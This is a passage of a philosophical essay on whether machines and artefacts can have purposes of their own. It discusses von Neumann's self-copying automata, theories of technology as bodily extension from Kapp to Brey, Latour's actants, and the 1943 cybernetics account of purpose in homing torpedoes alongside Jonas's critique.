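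Canguilhem relies on embryology for the proviso about parts and wholes. Hans Driesch separated the cells of a sea urchin embryo at the two-cell stage, and each cell grew into a complete, normal larva. When experimenters joined two eggs, they got a single, larger than normal larva. Cutting a watch in half does not produce two smaller watches. The biologist Courrier moved a rabbit's placenta from the uterus to the abdominal cavity, where it attached itself to the intestine and came to term. Canguilhem concludes that in one respect machines are *more* purposive than organisms, because each part of a watch has one job, whereas an intestine can apparently do the job of a uterus.

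These experiments count against the idea that an embryo contains a separate mechanism for each organ. They are weaker evidence against the idea that an embryo is any kind of machine, because each of Driesch's two cells carried a full set of genes. A machine with a full set of instructions in each half might also be able to rebuild itself from either half.

### Von Neumann's self-copying machine

In his 1948 lecture *The General and Logical Theory of Automata*, the mathematician John von Neumann explained how a machine could construct another machine of the same kind. He started from Alan Turing's proof that a single computing machine can imitate any other if given a description of it. Turing's machines only write symbols on a tape, but von Neumann wanted a machine whose output was another machine.

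He imagined a reservoir full of floating parts, of about a dozen kinds. The machine in the reservoir has three units:

- The constructor, A, reads a description of a machine and builds that machine from the parts.
- The copier, B, makes a duplicate of the description without carrying it out.
- The controller, C, starts A and then B, puts the duplicate description into the new machine and sets it free.

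Together, these units make up a machine, D, which can build anything but has no instructions yet. Now write a description of D, call it I_D, and put it inside D. The result is E:

D = A + B + C

E = D + I_D

When E runs, A follows I_D and builds a second D. B duplicates I_D, and C inserts the duplicate into the second D. This gives D + I_D, which is another E.

I_D describes only D, so it does not have to contain a description of itself, which would contain another, and so on for ever. E uses I_D twice, once as instructions to follow and once as an object to copy. Similarly, a cook can bake a cake from a recipe and then photocopy the recipe for a friend, so the recipe does not have to contain a picture of itself.

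Von Neumann compared the description to a gene, although he thought real genes probably contain only general cues. The description can also include an extra device, F, which the machine builds along with each copy of itself. A change in the part that describes F will pass to the machine's descendants without preventing them from reproducing. He thought that a machine below some level of complexity can make only things simpler than itself, but one above it can make its equal or something more complex.

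*From Idea to Reality*, a history of self-reproducing machines, traces the first version of one that also serves as a general-purpose factory to von Neumann's work. Pesavento (1995), in *von Neumann's Self-Reproducing Machine*, describes another version, in which the constructor reads a tape and builds patterns in a field of blank cells. Von Neumann left parts of this design unfinished, and other researchers completed and simplified it.

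### What self-copying shows about purpose

Canguilhem wrote that "machines do not construct other machines", and E is a counterexample, at least in theory. Somebody would have to build the first one, but after that there could be thousands of generations without further help. The existence of these machines would then depend on living organisation only at the start.

E still falls well short of Kant's tree. It makes others of its kind, but it does not produce its own materials, because the parts in the reservoir are ready-made. Its parts do not maintain one another either. If the copier wears out, nothing in the design makes the constructor replace it. In *Theory of Self-Reproducing Automata*, von Neumann remarked that a damaged membrane reconstructs itself but a short-circuited vacuum tube does not.

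A mule is almost the opposite of E. It is usually sterile, but it feeds itself and its cuts heal. The organisational account attributes purposes of its own to the mule but not to E, so on this account the inability to make copies is not why a watch lacks them. Canguilhem's proviso about a machine that constructs itself is therefore ambiguous. E constructs another E, but it does not continually construct *itself* as a mule does.

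An engineer could try to close this gap by making F a repair device, but then something would have to repair F. In the discussion after his lecture, von Neumann said that a second machine could check the first for errors, though nothing would check the second. A cell avoids this regress because its parts maintain one another. Von Neumann's scheme does not rule out a machine that does the same, with F repairing D and D rebuilding F. The machine's need for ready-made parts is not a decisive difference either, since animals also need to take in some molecules they cannot make.

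Suppose that F makes ball bearings instead, and that the thousandth generation still makes them long after the engineer has died. The ball bearings do nothing for the machines. If they have a purpose, it comes from what the engineer wanted, and copying the machines has not made that purpose their own. A device that mended the machine's own casing would be different. The engineer might have designed it too, but it would help keep the machine in existence whatever she had wanted. If the machine's parts maintained one another more generally, defenders of the organisational account would have reason to say that the mending served a purpose of the machine's own.

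It might be hard to tell which kind of device we were looking at. The neurophysiologist Warren McCulloch told von Neumann that he envied him for having a blueprint of what his machines were supposed to do, whereas biologists had to study "an alien, or enemy's, machine". Anyone who found the thousandth generation without the engineer's notes would likewise have to infer the parts' purposes from what they did.

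### Nicholson on organisms and machines

For Nicholson, the most important difference between organisms and machines is that organisms have intrinsic purposes and machines have only extrinsic ones. He therefore says that a whole machine has a function but a whole organism does not. He borrows an example from the philosopher Peter McLaughlin. An elephant's heart pumps blood for the good of the elephant, and the explanation ends there. The pump in an air conditioner helps the air conditioner work, which benefits its owner.

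Nicholson traces several other differences to this one. People make a machine's parts first and then assemble them, whereas an organism's parts develop within a whole that is already alive. The whole can also shape the parts. Experiments on newt embryos in the 1940s changed the number of chromosome sets in the cells, which changed the cells' size. In cross-section, a normal embryo's kidney duct is a ring of three to five cells. Cells with five sets of chromosomes are so large that only one to three stretch around the duct, yet the duct is about the same size.

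Nicholson also argues that a machine still exists when you switch it off, while an organism that stops working falls apart. This is true of a cat, but clinics keep human embryos frozen for years, and some develop normally after thawing. While frozen, an embryo does almost nothing to maintain itself. Nicholson's point therefore has to be about what organisms need under ordinary conditions, but it still clearly distinguishes them from watches.

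Biologists have learnt a lot by treating organisms as machines, which is puzzling if the two are so unlike. Nicholson's explanation is that the *parts* of an organism, considered separately, are like machines. A heart depends on the rest of the body for its production and upkeep, much as a watch depends on people. The comparison helps less with an early embryo, which does not yet have specialised parts.

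Nicholson does not think an artificial origin matters much. If biologists built a living system from scratch and it maintained and repaired itself, he says, it would act on its own behalf and by its own norms. He adds that nobody had yet done this. The "synthetic" cell of 2010 was an existing cell into which researchers had put a synthetic copy of a natural genome.

Given this concession, his contrast does not show that nothing people make could have purposes of its own. He uses "machine" for things that serve ends outside themselves, so an artefact that really maintained itself would not be a machine in his sense. The roboticist Joshua Bongard and the biologist Michael Levin object that such contrasts rely on an outdated idea of machines.

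## Hammers, wheels and stone tools as extensions of living bodies

Canguilhem described tools and machines as organs of the human species, which places him in a long tradition of treating technology as an extension of the body. If a hammer is a kind of arm, then its purpose seems to belong to the person swinging it, and a living body had to exist before the hammer. But "extension" has several meanings, which support different claims about whether agency comes before technology.

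### Kapp's hand and its copies

The German philosopher Ernst Kapp first stated the idea in full in 1877, in *Grundlinien einer Philosophie der Technik* ("Elements of a Philosophy of Technology") (Kapp, reprinted in part in 2013). He called his theory organ projection. Kapp pointed out that the Greek word *organon* first meant a part of the body, then the tool that copies it, and eventually the wood used to make the tool.

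*Organismus und Technik* (Liggieri and Tamborini, 2021) reprints the pages in which Kapp develops his main example, the hand. A forearm with a clenched fist is a natural hammer. A stone on a wooden handle is the simplest artificial one, because the handle lengthens the arm and the stone replaces the fist. Kapp thought he could recognise this form even in the largest steam hammers of his day. In the same way, a bent finger becomes a hook, a cupped hand a bowl, and a row of teeth a saw. The stones of a hand mill do the work of the molars, and a steam-powered mill is still essentially a pair of grinding stones.

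Kapp thought that early people projected their organs into tools unconsciously and noticed the likeness only afterwards. He relied partly on the philologist Lazarus Geiger, who traced the names of tools back to words for bodily activities. If Geiger was right, people had words for the activities before they had words for the tools. But this doesn't show that the tools got their shapes from organs, because people could have named a tool after what it does.

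Although Kapp put the body first, he also believed that people learn about their bodies from machines. Anatomists said the eye was built like a camera obscura, a dark box in which light from outside forms an upside-down image on the back wall. Kapp replied that the camera was built like the eye, as an unconscious copy of it, but he agreed that scientists had needed the copy to understand the original. The physicist Hermann von Helmholtz made a similar point about steam engines. He said eighteenth-century builders of automata had taken animals for clocks that nobody wound up, because they had not yet connected food with the power to move. So even if bodies came first causally, people sometimes had to understand the machine before they could understand the body.

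Kapp's claim that artefacts are copies of parts of the organism "without exception" is hard to believe. Brey (2000), in *Theories of Technology as Extension of Human Faculties*, gives fishing nets, books, lighters, telephones and aeroplanes as counterexamples. Comparing a fishing net to webbed fingers doesn't support Kapp's claim, because anything resembles anything else in some respect. According to a commentary in Liggieri and Tamborini's anthology, nobody could deliberately set out to invent something new if all technical progress came from unconscious copying.

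The same commentary points out another idea in Kapp's book, that whatever a machine achieves goes back to the human being whose intelligence constructed it. This is close to step 3 of the priority argument, the claim that a machine's purposes are those of its makers or users. Kapp's idea does not depend on shapes, so the likeness between a hammer and a fist does not support it.

### From the arm to the amoeba

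The philosopher Alfred Espinas brought organ projection to France. Canguilhem says that Espinas discussed it in a course on the will at Bordeaux in about 1890, and that some psychologists later credited Espinas with the idea, although he had repeatedly attributed it to Kapp. In this version, a flint, a club or a lever extends the movement of the arm and makes its blow stronger. Canguilhem thought this worked for hammers and levers but not for fire or the wheel, because they don't extend any organ or bodily movement.

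The archaeologist André Leroi-Gourhan looked for the origins of tool use much further back in the history of life, comparing it to the way an amoeba extends part of its body to surround its food. The amoeba does this without hands and presumably without planning. If the comparison is good, toolmaking is a special case of the way organisms, even very simple ones, reach into their surroundings and take hold of what they need.

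Unlike a carpenter's hammer, the amoeba's "arm" is made of the cell itself and flows back into it after the meal. But the difference is not always so clear. Some amoebae, such as those of the genus *Difflugia*, gather grains of sand and cement them into a shell that helps to protect the cell. On the organisational account, the shell might therefore be one of the constraints that the cell produces and depends on, like its membrane. A coat that somebody sews and wears through an Arctic winter might have a similar status. If so, some artefacts are literally parts of a living system and share its purposes, as a heart does.

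This would make the coat an organ, but not thereby an agent, since a heart is an organ and isn't an agent. But part of a larger organism can be an agent. A white blood cell serves the body it belongs to, and it also pursues bacteria, much as *E. coli* pursues food. So even if machines are organs of the human species, some of them might still be agents.

Leroi-Gourhan also thought that the history of technology resembles biological evolution. *Two Problems of the Biological Philosophy of Technology* (Feyles, 2022) describes how Leroi-Gourhan arranged archaeological finds in series, where each form of a utensil looks like a descendant of the one before. Physics also limits organisms and artefacts in the same way. A tuna, an ichthyosaur, a whale and a boat all have tapering bodies because of how water resists things moving through it.

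But Leroi-Gourhan recognised that the analogy has limits. Somebody always intends to make a tool, whereas we should be cautious about attributing purposes to evolution. Toolmakers also pass on what they have learnt, while animals do not normally pass on acquired characteristics to their offspring. Only the first difference matters for the priority claim, and the analogy with evolution does not remove that difference.

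Canguilhem built on this work when he described technology as a universal biological phenomenon, arguing against the idea that it is just applied science. The locomotive, which people call a marvel of science, got its cylinder and piston from pumps that engineers had developed to get water out of mines. James Watt perfected the double-acting steam engine in 1784. Sadi Carnot didn't publish his theory of heat engines until 1824, and engineers then ignored it for decades.

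Canguilhem is right that people often make things work before they understand why. This partly supports treating technology as a continuation of what living bodies do, because organisms also manage without theories. It is less clear that "biological" describes the purposes of technology well. The owner of a flooded mine wanted it drained in order to sell what was in it, and that aim makes sense only in a society with markets and property.

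### Three meanings of "extension"

The Canadian media theorist Marshall McLuhan gave his book *Understanding Media* the subtitle *The Extensions of Man*. According to Brey, he meant that technologies increase the power or speed of something that we already do. He did not claim that they copy the shapes of organs. Clothes help the skin to control the body's temperature, and a telephone lets the ear hear over long distances. McLuhan described a human being as "an organism that now wears its brain outside its skull" because electric media take over the work of the central nervous system.

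The American philosopher David Rothenberg held that tools extend our intentions. Brey finds it hard to understand how an intention could be extended. He proposes instead that people start with a body and a mind as means of carrying out their intentions, and that artefacts add to those means.

An extension might copy an organ's form, amplify a capacity, or serve an agent's ends. A hammer arguably does all three. It looks somewhat like an arm and a fist, it hits harder than a fist, and it helps the carpenter do what she wants.

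The wheel does not copy any human organ, since no part of our bodies turns freely on an axle. McLuhan called it "feet in rotation", but feet don't rotate. Some living things do have rotating parts, such as the flagella of *E. coli*, but the inventors of the wheel had never seen a flagellum, which is a good reason not to infer copying from resemblance. The wheel is better described as an amplifier, because a person can move a heavier load with a cart than without one. It is harder to say which capacity a potter's wheel amplifies, although it serves the potter's ends.

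Fire has no bodily model either. It does amplify some bodily capacities, since cooking does part of the work of digestion and a hearth supplements body heat. But we also use fire to see in the dark, and Brey points out that no human organ gives even a modest amount of light. He makes the same point about explosives and electromagnets. If "transforming matter", as hands do, were enough to make these things extensions of the hand, nearly everything would count as one. Unlike a hammer, fire can also exist without us. Lightning can start a fire, which need not serve anyone's ends until somebody puts it to use.

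Kapp said that a stylus is a lengthened finger. That may be a fair description, but it doesn't explain anything about the text a stylus is used to write. Writing amplifies memory and carries words further than a voice can. It can also serve someone's ends after her death, as when a will determines who gets her house.

Feyles thinks that writing shows a more general weakness in these theories. Leroi-Gourhan based his account on gestures and tools, but Feyles argues that neither tools nor machines are adequate models for information technologies. He proposes a third category based on Jacques Derrida's notion of writing. At the least, a theory of hammers does not explain how a written page has meaning. Ink marks must mean something to serve as a will, whereas a person can hammer a nail without expressing anything. Even if the meaning of the marks comes from people, as defenders of derived intentionality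 say, it does not come from amplifying a limb.

Of the three meanings, only serving an agent's ends fits all four examples. Brey says his version has no counterexamples, but that is because it stays very close to the usual definition of an artefact, which already includes a purpose. It is therefore not independent evidence for step 2, the claim that artefacts get their purposes from agents.

It also does not show that artefacts are not agents, because something can serve another's ends and still have its own. Canguilhem mentions that Aristotle described a slave as an animate machine. Slaves added to the means by which their masters got what they wanted, so they were extensions of their masters in Brey's sense. But they were also agents, with aims that their masters often tried to frustrate.

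### How much older life is than tools

The easiest part of the claim to check is that life came before tools. In *AI Is Life*, the astrobiologist Sara Walker puts the origin of life at about 3.8 billion years ago, and the oldest fossils that most researchers accept are about 3.5 billion years old. The oldest known stone tools, from Lomekwi in Kenya, are about 3.3 million years old. By either date, life is more than 1,000 times as old as these tools.

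The first tools may well be older, because wooden ones usually rot. But even if they were ten times as old, they would appear only in the last thirteen minutes. If bacteria are agents, living agents appeared vastly earlier than tools. If only animals with complex nervous systems are agents, they still came more than half a billion years before tools.

On Donald Davidson's view, technology might have come before agency, because only creatures with language can have beliefs and therefore be agents. Nobody knows when language began, but many researchers think it was long after people made stone tools at Lomekwi. If so, the Lomekwi toolmakers were not agents on his view, and step 1 is false if what they made was technology. A follower of Davidson could reply that the stones are not really artefacts, because nobody without beliefs could have made them on purpose. That reply is consistent with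 step 1, but it is odd to say this of tools that someone carefully struck from a larger stone. It seems more natural to conclude that some agents do not have language.

Other animals also make things. Spiders have been spinning webs for more than a hundred million years. A relative of the beaver was cutting wood in what is now Arctic Canada about four million years ago, before the Lomekwi tools were made, although it may not have built dams. New Caledonian crows make hooks out of twigs to pull insect larvae from holes in wood.

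Some of these things may not be artefacts, because it is unclear whether the animals made them on purpose. The Swedish zoologist Lars Wilsson raised young beavers that had never seen a dam, and they built dams anyway. Beavers also piled material against a loudspeaker playing the sound of running water. This shows that sound guides beavers, but not whether they are trying to stop the water. Their dam-building could be a reflex with no goal behind it, but people also respond to misleading signs when they are acting for a purpose, as when someone gets up to answer a doorbell on the television.

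Capuchin monkeys in Brazil, by contrast, hit stones together and produce sharp flakes that look like simple human tools, but researchers have not seen them use the flakes to cut anything. An object can therefore have the shape of a tool without being one. This fits Nahas's view that a rock is *for* something only in somebody's activity.

These cases all fit the rule that living things came first, but they show that the rule should not be about human beings specifically. If a crow's hook is an artefact, then some technology comes from agents other than people.

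### Walker's broader idea of technology

Walker rejects the sharp distinction between life and technology on which these comparisons of dates depend. She defines technology as the application of knowledge that makes new things possible, and by knowledge she means information that selection has built up over time. Wings and photosynthesis are technologies in this sense. So is the machinery cells use to turn genes into proteins, which Walker thinks arose roughly 3.8 billion years ago. If she is right, technology is about as old as life, and there may never have been living agents without it.

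This is partly a matter of definition. Nobody made the first protein-building machinery on purpose, so it is not an artefact in the usual sense and does not change the dates for artefacts. But Walker also claims that technology *is* life. By "life" she means everything that can exist only because of evolution and selection. She reserves "alive" for things that are actively carrying out those processes, so a dead cat is life but is not alive.

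Walker counts a satellite as life too. Nobody could have put one into orbit without Newton's law of gravitation, and Newton relied on geometry and on devices for measuring time. None of this would have happened if organisms capable of abstract thought had not evolved. Walker presents this as a way of unifying biology and technology, but someone who thinks agency comes before technology can agree with nearly all of it, because it is an unusually thorough account of how machines depend on living things for their origin.

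Counting a machine as life in Walker's sense also does little to show that it is an agent. The dead cat is life in that sense, and it doesn't do anything. Showing that a language model belongs to the same long history as a raven would not be enough to show that the model acts, because pencils belong to that history too.

Walker suggests that the way people select what to build may differ only in degree from the way evolution selected people. If so, the priority argument faces a further challenge, because it is hard to see why design should give things only borrowed purposes while evolution gives organisms purposes of their own. Someone who accepts the organisational account can answer that whether a thing has its own purposes depends on whether it maintains itself now, not on how it was produced.

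### Stiegler on humans and their tools

The Lomekwi tools are older than the oldest known fossils of the genus *Homo*, and about ten times as old as our species. Our ancestors made stone tools for millions of years while their hands and brains were still changing, and toolmaking probably affected how both evolved. If so, the human hand is partly a result of hammering, and Kapp's favourite example, in which the hand supposedly served as a model for the hammer, is misleading.

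Restuccia (2020) reports that the French philosopher Bernard Stiegler made a similar but more general objection. Writers on technology use the word "exteriorisation" for the passing of human abilities into tools, and Stiegler criticised it because it suggests that those abilities were at first entirely inside us. The same writers start from the idea that human beings are technical by nature, and if so, there was no complete inner human being to exteriorise. On Stiegler's view, humans and their tools formed each other.

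This is a good objection to the claim that *human* agency came before technology. Human beings may never have existed without artefacts. Tools also still shape what people want. Nobody could have wanted to be a concert pianist before there were pianos. Rothenberg likewise says that artefacts change our intentions and produce new ones.

The idea that humans and tools formed each other is not a good objection to the claim that living agents came before technology. An animal that could pick up a stone had to exist before that process could begin. The creatures that first broke stones to get sharp edges were not human, but they were already looking for food and avoiding predators, as their ancestors had done without tools for hundreds of millions of years.

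Stiegler's argument complicates step 2 because it means that purposes do not pass only from agents to artefacts. A pianist gives the piano its function, but her ambition comes partly from the piano. The piano still has no ambitions of its own, just as Everest gives mountaineers a goal without having any goals itself.

### Simondon and the cooling fins

Kapp and McLuhan both start from the human body. The French philosopher Gilbert Simondon, however, argued in a 1958 book that industrial machines develop partly by a logic of their own. According to *Technologie, milieu et travail vivant* (Angelini, 2022), Simondon thought it wrong to see these machines as mere extensions of bodily power, because much of their development depends on their materials and on how their parts work together.

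Simondon distinguished abstract from concrete technical objects. Feyles illustrates the difference with a hammer, whose handle could just as well be the handle of an axe. A part of a highly developed engine may be useless in any other engine, just as a lion's tooth would not work in a zebra's mouth. Parts of concrete objects also tend to have more than one function. The fins on an advanced engine get rid of heat and stop the cylinder head from losing its shape. Mammals' skin similarly protects the body, senses things and helps regulate temperature.

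A concrete object is also closely connected with its surroundings. A locomotive needs a railway, both the rails and the landscape they run through. Simondon called these surroundings the machine's "associated milieu", and a machine relates to its milieu much as an animal does to its habitat.

Stiegler took Simondon to mean that, in the industrial age, humans are no longer the intentional source of technical change. They only operate it, and carry out a "quasi-intentionality" that belongs to the machine. Feyles thinks this reading is too one-sided. Simondon also wrote that technical objects only tend towards concreteness, while living things are concrete from the start. Angelini likewise finds both sides in Simondon's work, since Simondon insisted that technology remains secondary to nature.

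Simondon's examples show that engineers don't decide everything about a machine. They may want a lighter engine, but metal and heat determine which designs will work. These constraints don't give the machine a goal. Chess openings such as the Sicilian Defence also develop by a logic that no single player chose, without having goals of their own.

As an engine becomes more concrete, its parts depend more on the whole, as Kant required of a natural purpose. But like the parts of Kant's watch and unlike those of his tree, they still do not produce one another. If a fin breaks off, the engine doesn't grow another.

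### Latour, the gun and the speed bump

The sociologist Bruno Latour thought it was a mistake to start by dividing people who act from the things they use. Parente (2016), in *Los artefactos en cuanto posibilitadores de acción*, explains that Latour counted anything that makes a difference to a state of affairs as an actor, including knives, which cut, and kettles, which boil water. He preferred the word "actant", borrowed from the study of narrative, for things that we would not normally call agents. When someone shoots another person dead, he said, the killer is the combination of shooter and gun, and responsibility for the action is spread over both.

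His other well-known example is the speed bump, called a sleeping policeman in some countries. A police officer could stand in the road and make drivers slow down, but a lump of concrete does the same job. Kirchhoff, in *Material Agency*, calls this an argument by parity. If a person and a thing together produce some behaviour, and the thing plays the functional role a person normally would, their contributions supposedly do not differ in principle.

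Parente replies that the symmetry depends on a hidden asymmetry. A speed bump does what it does because a designer gave it that task and somebody chose where to put it. Only people can "inscribe" programmes of action into things in this way. We can extend the objection to what each party wants. The council wants children to cross safely, and the driver wants to protect her suspension. The bump wants neither, and a ridge left by a landslide would slow the traffic just as well.

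Latour might answer that he was not talking about wants. A sociologist explaining why people drive slowly on a street should mention the bump. But then Latour's actants are not agents in the sense that matters to the priority argument. If making a difference were enough for agency, the moon would be an agent because it causes tides.

The anthropologist Alfred Gell, whom Parente also discusses, had a more moderate view. He called people primary agents because they can start things by willing or intending them, and artefacts secondary agents because primary agents act through them. For example, a soldier's agency is partly in the mines he has laid. This explains why we can blame him for an explosion that happens when he is far away, without thinking that the mine decided to go off.

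Kirchhoff also denies that people and things contribute in the same way, but he does not think that artefacts are passive. A blind man's cane changes what he can perceive and therefore what he can do. To explain how he finds his way, we have to mention both the cane and the man, but his living body contributes something that the cane doesn't.

These replies work well for guns, mines and canes, but they do not show that every artefact must be like them. Parente says that a hydraulic door closer is not autonomous because it does not give itself the programme of closing doors. This reason for denying agency to the door closer would not apply to a machine that really did set its own goals, if there were one.

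### Whose ends a machine serves

Pieper (2024), in *Technology as a Strategy of the Human?*, objects that theories of extension usually consider one person and one tool, then draw conclusions about "the human" in general. Pieper contrasts these theories with the view of technology as a fetish, which holds that people credit machines with almost magical powers because they overlook the labour, materials and unequal trade that machines depend on.

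Andreas Malm and Alf Hornborg, whom Pieper discusses, argue that steam engines in nineteenth-century Britain helped factory owners to control British workers and exploit colonies, as well as helping humanity to control nature. Pieper makes a similar point about AI, which depends on badly paid people to label data and monitor systems. The benefits and harms of modern technology are also shared unequally. Between 1990 and 2015, the richest tenth of the world's population caused 52 per cent of carbon emissions, while the poorest half caused 7 per cent.

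Pieper concludes that technology always simplifies two kinds of causes, physical and social. Someone who switches on a lamp doesn't have to know how a generator works or deal with the people who mined the copper for the wires. Extension theories cover the first kind of simplification but tend to leave out the second. Pieper thinks followers of Latour often overlook the second kind too, because they trace connections between individual people and things but show little interest in large inequalities of power.

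This matters for step 3 of the priority argument, because a machine's makers and users may disagree. In a textile mill, the engineer, the owner and the weaver might want different things from the same loom. Angelini quotes an 1822 treatise on industrial mechanics in which the worker becomes the machine's auxiliary, and even its instrument. It would be strange to call the loom an extension of such a worker's body. McLuhan saw a similar danger in electric media, and asked, "Who owns your extended eyes?"

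A defender of priority can accept all this, since the owner's purposes are still a person's purposes and the loom has none of its own. But they then have to say whose purpose counts as the machine's when people disagree. The mill owner may have bought the loom to cut wages, while the weaver uses it to make a living. If we say the loom is for both, it no longer has a single purpose that a maker gave it. If we choose the owner's purpose because he has more power, we need a reason to think that power determines what a machine is for.

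## A target-seeking torpedo, and whether feedback gives a machine a goal

In 1943, the German and American navies began to use torpedoes that picked up the noise of a vessel's propellers and steered towards it, turning when the vessel turned. Unlike a hammer, such a torpedo corrects its own course towards its target. Also in 1943, three scientists argued that a machine of this kind is purposeful in its own behaviour, as a cat is when it chases a mouse. If they were right, it is less obvious that a machine's purposes are only those of its makers and users.

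### Steering by the size of the error

A homing torpedo works by negative feedback, which means that it detects how far off target it is and uses this to reduce the error. Suppose it is pointing 16 degrees to the right of a ship, and every second it turns back by half of the remaining error. The error then falls from 16 degrees to 8, 4, 2 and 1. If k is the fraction that it corrects each second, the rule is:

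new error = (1 − k) × old error

Now suppose a wave knocks the torpedo 6 degrees further off when the error is down to 4. The error rises to 10 degrees, then falls to 5 and 2.5 over the next two seconds, without anyone having to know about the wave in advance.

The torpedo also misses if it corrects too strongly. If k is 2.5, the error goes from 16 to −24, then 36, then −54, where a minus sign means the torpedo is pointing to the left of the ship. It swings further each time. If a mechanic connects the rudder backwards, so that k is −0.5, the feedback is positive and the error grows from 16 to 24 and then 36, always on the same side.

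### The classification of 1943

The physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth, the mathematician Norbert Wiener and the engineer Julian Bigelow made their case in a seven-page paper that helped to found cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. Pickering, in *The Birth of Cybernetics*, traces the paper to Wiener and Bigelow's attempt to build an anti-aircraft predictor, a device to forecast where an enemy plane would be when a shell reached it.

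In *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*, Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow (1943) classify behaviour from the outside, by how an object and its surroundings affect each other. Behaviour is active if the object supplies the energy for it, so a soaring bird's flight is not active. Active behaviour is purposeful if we can interpret it as directed to a goal, meaning a final condition in which the object stands in a definite relation to another object or event.

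Some purposeful behaviour uses no feedback once it has begun. A snake, for example, strikes at a frog too quickly to correct the movement by sight. The paper calls purposeful behaviour guided by feedback "teleological", and it may or may not involve prediction. An amoeba follows whatever attracts it, but a cat chasing a mouse runs towards where the mouse will be. Throwing a stone at a moving target is harder still, because the thrower has to predict the paths of both the target and the stone.

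Rosenblueth and colleagues thought that only some machines are purposeful. A clock is designed for a purpose, but its hands are not moving towards any final position. A gunner can fire a gun at random, and people design roulette wheels to have no goal. But a torpedo with a target-seeking mechanism is, they say, "intrinsically purposeful".

They use "intrinsically" to contrast the torpedo with the gun. A gunner aims the gun, whereas a homing torpedo's own movements depend on where the target is. This is a real difference, but it does not show that the goal belongs to the torpedo in the way staying alive is said to belong to an organism. A secretary, for example, may correct every error in a letter without sharing any of the aims of the person who dictated it.

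The comparison with animals still led to a useful hypothesis about the cerebellum, a part of the brain at the back of the head. People with damage to it may have no obvious trouble at rest, but when they lift a glass of water, their hand swings more and more widely as it approaches their mouth, and the water spills. This looks much like the torpedo that corrects too strongly. Rosenblueth and colleagues therefore suggested that the cerebellum's main job is to control feedback in purposeful movement.

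Nahas thinks we should read the comparison as an analogy of proportion, which means only that a torpedo is related to a ship as a cat is to a mouse. The 1943 paper fits this reading, since it emphasises how much organisms and machines differ inside. It says that the ultimate model of a cat is another cat, whether born or synthesised in a laboratory.

### Purpose without looking inside

Nahas traces the artefact model, which treats organisms' purposes as like those of machines, back to American philosophers and psychologists of the 1910s. Wiener had attended courses at Harvard by two of them, Edwin Holt and Ralph Barton Perry. Holt imagined a swimming creature with a light-sensitive spot on one side that moves a fin on the other. With only one spot and fin, the creature can only turn, but a second pair lets it swim towards the light. Holt located the purpose in the relation between the whole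 creature's behaviour and the light, rather than in the fins or a hidden mind.

Perry doubted that this was enough. He pointed out that someone can hunt for a pin when there is no pin in the room, so the goal cannot just be an object in the surroundings. He also thought that purpose in the full sense requires learning. If an animal tries one way of opening a box, fails and tries another, we can distinguish its goal from the means it is using. A thermostat has only one means and does not try another when that fails.

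In 1950 the philosopher Richard Taylor made similar objections to the cyberneticians. He pointed out that Arthur's knights sought the Holy Grail, which may never have existed and, if it didn't, could not have sent them any signals. He also argued that the 1943 definition makes a roulette wheel purposeful if someone adds a weight to it, and a clock purposeful if it happens to break down at midnight on New Year's Day. Rosenblueth and Wiener in effect accepted part of this. They widened their classification to include passive purposeful behaviour, with a compass needle and a weighted roulette wheel as examples, and insisted that we must be able to recognise a purpose from the act and not from the structure of the thing that acts.

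But a machine's behaviour does not always reveal its goal. Suppose a steady current pushes our first torpedo, the one that corrects half its error, a further 3 degrees to the right every second. The error will settle at 6 degrees, where each correction only cancels the latest push. Someone watching might conclude that the torpedo's goal is to point 6 degrees to the right of ships. An engineer who opened it up would find that it is set to steer towards zero error, and would say that it is failing. We can only tell that it is failing by looking at the mechanism or asking the people who built it.

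### Jonas on missing a target

Hans Jonas, a German-born philosopher, published a critique of cybernetics in 1953. He began by arguing that defining a goal as a final condition is far too broad. A clock that runs down reaches a final condition when it stops, but nobody thinks stopping was its goal.

This is a good objection to the definition of purposeful behaviour, but it is weaker against the idea of feedback. Sound from the ship guides the torpedo, whereas nothing about the clock's final state guides the clock towards it. The torpedo also differs from a marble that rolls to the bottom of a bowl, because gravity moves the marble directly, while the sound only controls how the torpedo uses its own power. So a cybernetician who required both feedback and a separate source of energy could count the torpedo as purposeful but exclude the clock and the marble.

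Jonas's next, more fundamental argument is that the torpedo has no goal of its own, even if its movements follow the same equation as those of the patient with a tremor. When the patient spills his water, he fails to get what he himself wanted, whereas a torpedo that misses fails to give the navy what it wanted.

The torpedo with the backwards rudder supports Jonas. It reliably turns away from every ship it detects, so we could call it a broken ship-seeker or an excellent ship-avoider. Its movements give us no reason to prefer the first description, and if the navy decided it needed decoys, the second would become the natural one. The patient's tremor, by contrast, is still a failure even if somebody else finds a use for it.

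Someone who thinks the torpedo has a goal might object that Jonas begs the question by assuming that the patient has goals and the torpedo does not. The objection is partly fair. We know about the patient's goal because he can tell us he is thirsty, and because people like him have wants. But the cyberneticians hoped to establish purpose from behaviour alone, and Jonas's two cases show that similar behaviour can leave it unclear whose goal is being pursued.

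Jonas also considered steering by a human pilot. The pilot corrects his course much as a mechanism would, but he does so to reach a harbour, where he wants to deliver a cargo or see his family. A theory of feedback describes the steering but leaves out these further ends. Jonas thought the cyberneticians had confused serving a purpose with pursuing one. He saw no reason to treat the pilot and his ship as one purposeful whole, since we can identify the pilot as the part that has the purpose.

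However, an engineer could give a machine further ends of a sort by having one feedback loop set the target for another. A ship's autopilot, for example, sets a heading in order to stay on a route, and a third loop could set the route to save fuel. This machine would have a hierarchy of goals, but its owner would still have chosen the highest one, saving fuel, and adding more loops would still leave someone to choose the highest goal. Jonas therefore needed to explain how any being could have an end that nobody gave it.

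### A being whose existence is its own task

Jonas found his answer in metabolism. An organism has to achieve its continued existence by constantly replacing its material, which is why he called living things creatures of need. An animal's senses are connected to its muscles, much as a servomechanism (a machine that corrects itself by feedback) connects a microphone to a rudder, but the animal perceives and moves because it needs something, and what happens matters to it.

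The organisational account keeps this emphasis on self-maintenance. But Jonas also held that we understand purpose through our own experience of wanting and striving, and that this experience is our evidence of purpose elsewhere in nature. He knew that scientists regarded reasoning from ourselves to other organisms as a kind of treason, but he thought that without it we would have to accept a purely mechanical view of everything, including human beings.

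The philosopher Carl Sachs argues in *Naturalized Teleology* (2023) that Jonas was right about cybernetics but wrong to think that only lived experience could ground a better account. Sachs thinks modern work on biological organisation succeeds where cybernetics failed, without asking what it is like to be an organism. Sachs leaves open whether a broader philosophy of nature, as opposed to a scientific research programme, should still draw on Jonas's appeal to experience.

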